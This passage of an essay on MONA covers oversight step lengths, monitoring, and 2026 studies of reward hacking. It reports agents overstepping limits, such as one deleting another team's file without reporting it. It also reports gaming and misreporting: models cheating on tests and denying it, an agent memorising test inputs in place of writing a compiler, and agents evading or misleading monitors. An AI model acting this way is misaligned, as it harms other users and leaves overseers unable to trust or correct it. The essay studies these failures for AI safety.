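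The best length depends on how much more an agent learns from a judgement of a longer step. If the value of a judgement were proportional to the length it covers, half-hour steps would be best here, because they let people judge the most work. In the early experiments with video clips, longer clips were more informative but less informative per frame, so the value probably grows more slowly than the length. If it grows with the square root of the length, so that an agent learns twice as much from a judgement of a step four times as long, the best length is about 14 minutes.

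An overseer could also ignore the record and judge only the finished report. First gradings in *GDPval* took 109 minutes on average, and at that rate 10,000 minutes would be enough for 91 judgements. Ordinary RL could use each judgement to reinforce choices from the whole day, whereas MONA with half-hour steps would use it to reinforce only choices from the last half hour.

### The safety ceiling

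Both cost and safety limit step length. According to Farquhar and colleagues, designers should choose the largest step they can judge accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than any in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect.

Lindner's similar rule against irreversible harm still allows fairly long steps. Lindner told Filan that designers might let an agent work on a research task for about an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. Lindner wants the longest safe step because a longer step gives the agent more room to discover better strategies.

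The limits set by accuracy and by harm can be very different. An overseer may need an hour to judge a minute of difficult statistics that can't hurt anyone, but an agent can do irreversible damage with a command that takes seconds to read. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent in tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

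A shorter step would not have saved the file, because the deletion was itself a very short step. Someone would have had to judge the command before the agent ran it, or take away the agent's permission to delete files. Farquhar and colleagues mention removing permissions as a sensible precaution, but designers must know in advance which actions are risky. Keeping a backup would also help, because a deletion that people can undo no longer limits the length of the step.

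Limiting steps to somewhat less than the length that minimises overseers' total time adds little to that total. In the example, a 15-minute limit raises it from 384 minutes to 456. A five-minute limit raises it to 984, and halving that limit nearly doubles the total, because overseers then spend almost all their time re-learning the situation.

If designers use a longer optimisation horizon, the ceiling on harm must apply to the whole horizon. An agent trained on half-hour steps with a horizon of four can learn hacks that take two hours to work. The ceiling on accuracy still applies to each half hour, because that is what the overseer judges.

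### Stronger agents and better tools

Farquhar and colleagues warn that the ceiling on step length may fall as agents become more capable. An agent that works ten times as fast takes as many actions in three minutes as it did before in half an hour, so designers who compare agents should count actions as well as minutes. A more capable agent may also do more harm with each action and find ways to mislead its overseer within a single step.

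Better oversight tools can raise the maximum accuracy. Lindner imagines combining MONA with amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge, and choosing a step length at which the combination produces good judgements. When Filan asked how long an AI would need to corrupt its oversight, Lindner suggested finding a range of step lengths that designers can argue is safe, and a range of longer steps that only tests suggest is safe. Designers would then have to decide how far to rely on the tests.

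A better tool can either shorten or lengthen the step length that minimises judging time. A tool that explains the situation to the overseer might halve $a$, which would lower this length from 30 minutes to 21. A tool that finds contradictions between distant actions might halve $d$, which would raise it to 42. Both tools would save the same amount of time, reducing the time needed to judge the day to 300 minutes.

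Tools help less with irreversible harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of the data at 9:04, even a good summary of what it did between 9:00 and 9:30 arrives too late to prevent the loss.

### Setting the length in practice

A designer could first end a step just before each irreversible action, much as in Karnofsky's version. For the rest of the work, step length needs a limit based on accuracy. The designer could find that limit with the test proposed earlier, by taking records that contain known mistakes and cutting them to different lengths. Some of the mistakes should involve two actions far apart, or the test will miss the errors that make long steps hard to judge. With at least three lengths, the test would also give rough values for $a$, $b$ and $d$.

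Suppose overseers can judge steps of up to 45 minutes accurately, but miss too many mistakes in longer ones however much time they have, and need at least four minutes of work in a step to recognise its purpose. If $a$ is 9, steps of 30 minutes take the least time to judge, and that length is within both limits. If predicting consequences raises $a$ to 36, the length that takes the least time rises to 60 minutes, so the designer should stop at 45. Judging the day then takes 696 minutes instead of 672, a small increase that keeps the judgements accurate.

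Sometimes no step length will work. An overseer may need ten minutes of context to understand what an agent is doing in a live system, while the agent could do serious damage in two minutes. The designer then has to change something else, for example by restricting the agent's permissions, moving the work to a copy of the system, or having the agent write proposals that people judge before they are carried out.

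The test also needs repeating during training, because a limit based on the untrained agent may soon be too high.

### The cost in capability

Even a well-chosen step length can produce a weaker agent. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines one team that has to train its AI with process-based supervision and another that can use any method. Once AI is advanced enough to transform the world, he expects the second team's AI to be far more powerful, and he thinks the first team's might not be able to do anything significant. For the AI systems of 2023, when he wrote this, he thought the restriction might not weaken them and might even make them more capable, because they weren't very good at working things out for themselves.

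Part of the problem is that the trained AI doesn't care whether the project succeeds. Byrnes compares it to an employee who writes each email believing that the world will end just before they press "Send", and that their boss will then judge them on that email alone. Even a lazy employee usually cares a little about next week's meeting, but this one cares about the email's consequences only if the boss is likely to think of them.

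For instance, the iron supplement agent might benefit from writing careful notes at ten o'clock for use at three. Ordinary RL can reinforce this note-taking because it leads to a better report. In myopic training, the agent learns to take notes only if the overseer realises at ten o'clock that they will be useful.

Overseers would therefore need a lot of context, and Byrnes's objection becomes stronger as projects get longer. Suppose an auditor arrives at a random point in a project, and catching up takes a tenth of the time the agent has already spent on it. If the project takes one eight-hour day, this adds about 24 minutes to the average audit. If it takes forty such days, this adds about 16 hours. Good notes could make catching up faster. An overseer who follows the project from the start doesn't need to catch up, but has to keep up with every step.

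Lindner conceded to Filan that approval feedback is expensive, but suggested that it might let an agent learn from fewer attempts. Suppose the agent searches well in one attempt in ten and analyses the results well in one attempt in ten. Only one attempt in a hundred does both, so an agent rewarded only for excellent reports rarely has a success to learn from. If overseers approve of good searches directly, one attempt in ten gives the agent a success to learn from. Once it has learned to search well, about one attempt in ten will also end in an excellent report.

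Lindner's team first noticed this effect in the gridworld and later in the language-model experiments. It may let MONA learn from less data, but ordinary RL can get some of the same benefit from rewards for individual steps. Nobody has shown that the saving in data is large enough to offset the overseers' time.

MONA improved the agent's real performance in the programming experiment because the reward that ordinary RL maximised was flawed. But the researchers designed that experiment so that ordinary RL would learn to hack, which makes it a poor guide to the average task. Lindner thinks MONA could plausibly help with current ways of building AI systems too. In pilots, agents with learned approval rarely completed their task, and Heath considers recovering capability with safe oversight the main open problem.

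### Good results that nobody foresaw

Agents trained with MONA may also miss good strategies that nobody foresees, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Byrnes expects careful, AI-assisted audits to reduce this loss but not eliminate it. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agents also won't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how common and how important the real improvements and the hacks are. Suppose ordinary RL would find ten strategies that no overseer would have approved, of which eight are real improvements worth 5 points each and two are hacks. Giving up all ten is worthwhile only if the two hacks together do more than 40 points of harm. In Go, where the reward is exactly right, none of the ten would be a hack and MONA would only lose good moves. In a task where raters judge a report they only partly understand, more of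 the unexpected successes will be hacks. Designers can't just count the hacks, because people mistake the most important ones for improvements.

Lindner expects MONA to produce systems that are well above human level in some areas and could, for example, automate research on AI safety. He doesn't claim that it could match the best result of ordinary RL with a good reward. If he is right, the lost capability may be acceptable to developers who need a very capable system but not the most capable one possible. It would be harder to accept for a company whose competitors use ordinary RL.

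### The 2025 advice and current agents

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of then-current systems to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA. They expected people to catch most hacks. They also thought the agents of the time were too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify the performance lost by using MONA.

They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Training against a weak monitor, they argued, is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. They also warned against full-horizon RL for any system whose reward includes something like a monitor, unless its developers accept hidden reasoning.

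Reward hacking is now easy to find in leading models, but its rate varies widely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. In the Gray Swan tests that Faisal describes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

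The low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of hacking they know how to test for, which supports the 2025 advice. But the tests had only 25 scenarios, and they can't show how often a model hacks in ways nobody has thought to test.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test because its tasks are longer. Agents were given 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, with a limit of two to ten hours per attempt. In 13.8% of 1,300 attempts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the tests. Desai and colleagues point out that long tasks give agents the time and access to look for shortcuts.

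Guarding against exploits took a lot of human work in advance. Eleven people wrote the 20 tasks, with hidden tests and a reference solution for each. The team also had an AI agent search for ways to cheat, and people reviewed the results before approving a task. Once such checks exist, they can score any number of attempts. Suppose building them takes 100 hours for one task, while judging a day-long attempt in half-hour steps takes 6.4 hours. By the 16th attempt, judging steps would have taken more time than building the checks, and RL often involves many more attempts. For tasks that a program can check, people's time may be better spent on writing good checks than on approving steps.

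Weaker checks give less protection as the work gets longer. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

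Some of this gap is probably incompetence, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. An agent may honestly try to build features that work together and fail, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they were making more mistakes. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. The result still matters for human budgets because these agents write more code than any developer can review. If people rely on visible tests instead, they will learn less about the code's quality as programs get larger.

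None of these studies compared training methods, so they don't show how much hacking MONA would prevent. An agent can write a table of memorised answers in a single step, and myopic training would not stop it. Even an exploit that takes many steps may come from something the model learned elsewhere, not from rewards passed back through a long trajectory.

The assumption that agents work on low-stakes tasks now holds less well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a long-running model. The model failed in new ways that the evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI restored limited access after building new evaluations, monitoring whole trajectories and giving users more control. The developers noticed the problems and responded, much as Farquhar and colleagues had advised, but only after people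 had started using the model.

OpenAI also concluded that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for such models, because it doesn't reveal the intent of the whole trajectory. Designers who train on half-hour steps may therefore still need someone to read whole days of work. With the invented figures above, reading one day carefully takes as long as judging about 100 half-hour steps. If the reader's verdict isn't used as a reward, it gives the agent no new incentive to plan a hack across the day.

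### How developers train long-horizon agents

Recent training methods mostly avoid human judgement of individual steps. *QwenGyre* (2026), a system for training agents over hundreds of interactions, rewards the outcome of the whole task. It also has to handle agents that run out of time, since giving every unfinished attempt the same failing score doesn't reflect how far each one got.

Other researchers add automatic scores during a task. *Tev* (2026) provides 1,170 tasks with programs that measure progress, and turns that progress into a reward for each step. A model trained with these rewards matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on a set of computing and mathematics tasks when each model had five tries. Designers could use such scores in myopic training, because progress within a step is an immediate reward. But an agent that learned only from these scores would neglect steps whose benefits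 come later, so someone would still have to judge which steps will help later.

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use an AI judge that reads the first part of a coding attempt and predicts its final reward, using criteria based on earlier tasks. Training with these predictions did 1.9 percentage points better than a method that ran every attempt to the end, and used 52.7% fewer tokens. This supports the idea that judging unfinished work can make training more efficient. But it doesn't make the training safe, because a judge that accurately predicts rewards may also give high scores to the early steps of a successful reward hack.

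Longer training examples don't always help. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* that agents trained to imitate only the first 12,000 tokens of example trajectories solved 29 tasks, compared with 26 for those trained on 16,000 tokens. The shorter training also took 30% less time. Very short examples made agents stop too early, and long ones made them keep going too long.

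*Long-MDR* (2026) reports that training research agents on long trajectories from the start fails. A weak agent wastes its long attempts, and later it stops exploring before it has learned all it could. The paper's method therefore starts with short attempts and gradually lengthens them. This makes sense for efficiency, but it lets agents act for longer as they become more capable, which is when the safety ceiling may be falling.

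The 2025 advice still seems right for most training on tasks that programs can check well. Good checks cost less than human approval for every step, and there is no evidence that MONA can train a competitive long-horizon agent. The exception for hidden failures now covers more cases, because agents work for longer, developers rely more on automatic checks, and some of the agents' mistakes affect other people's work. Farquhar and colleagues' reason for using MONA already applies to a developer who rewards an agent for satisfying a monitor and couldn't accept the agent learning to evade it.
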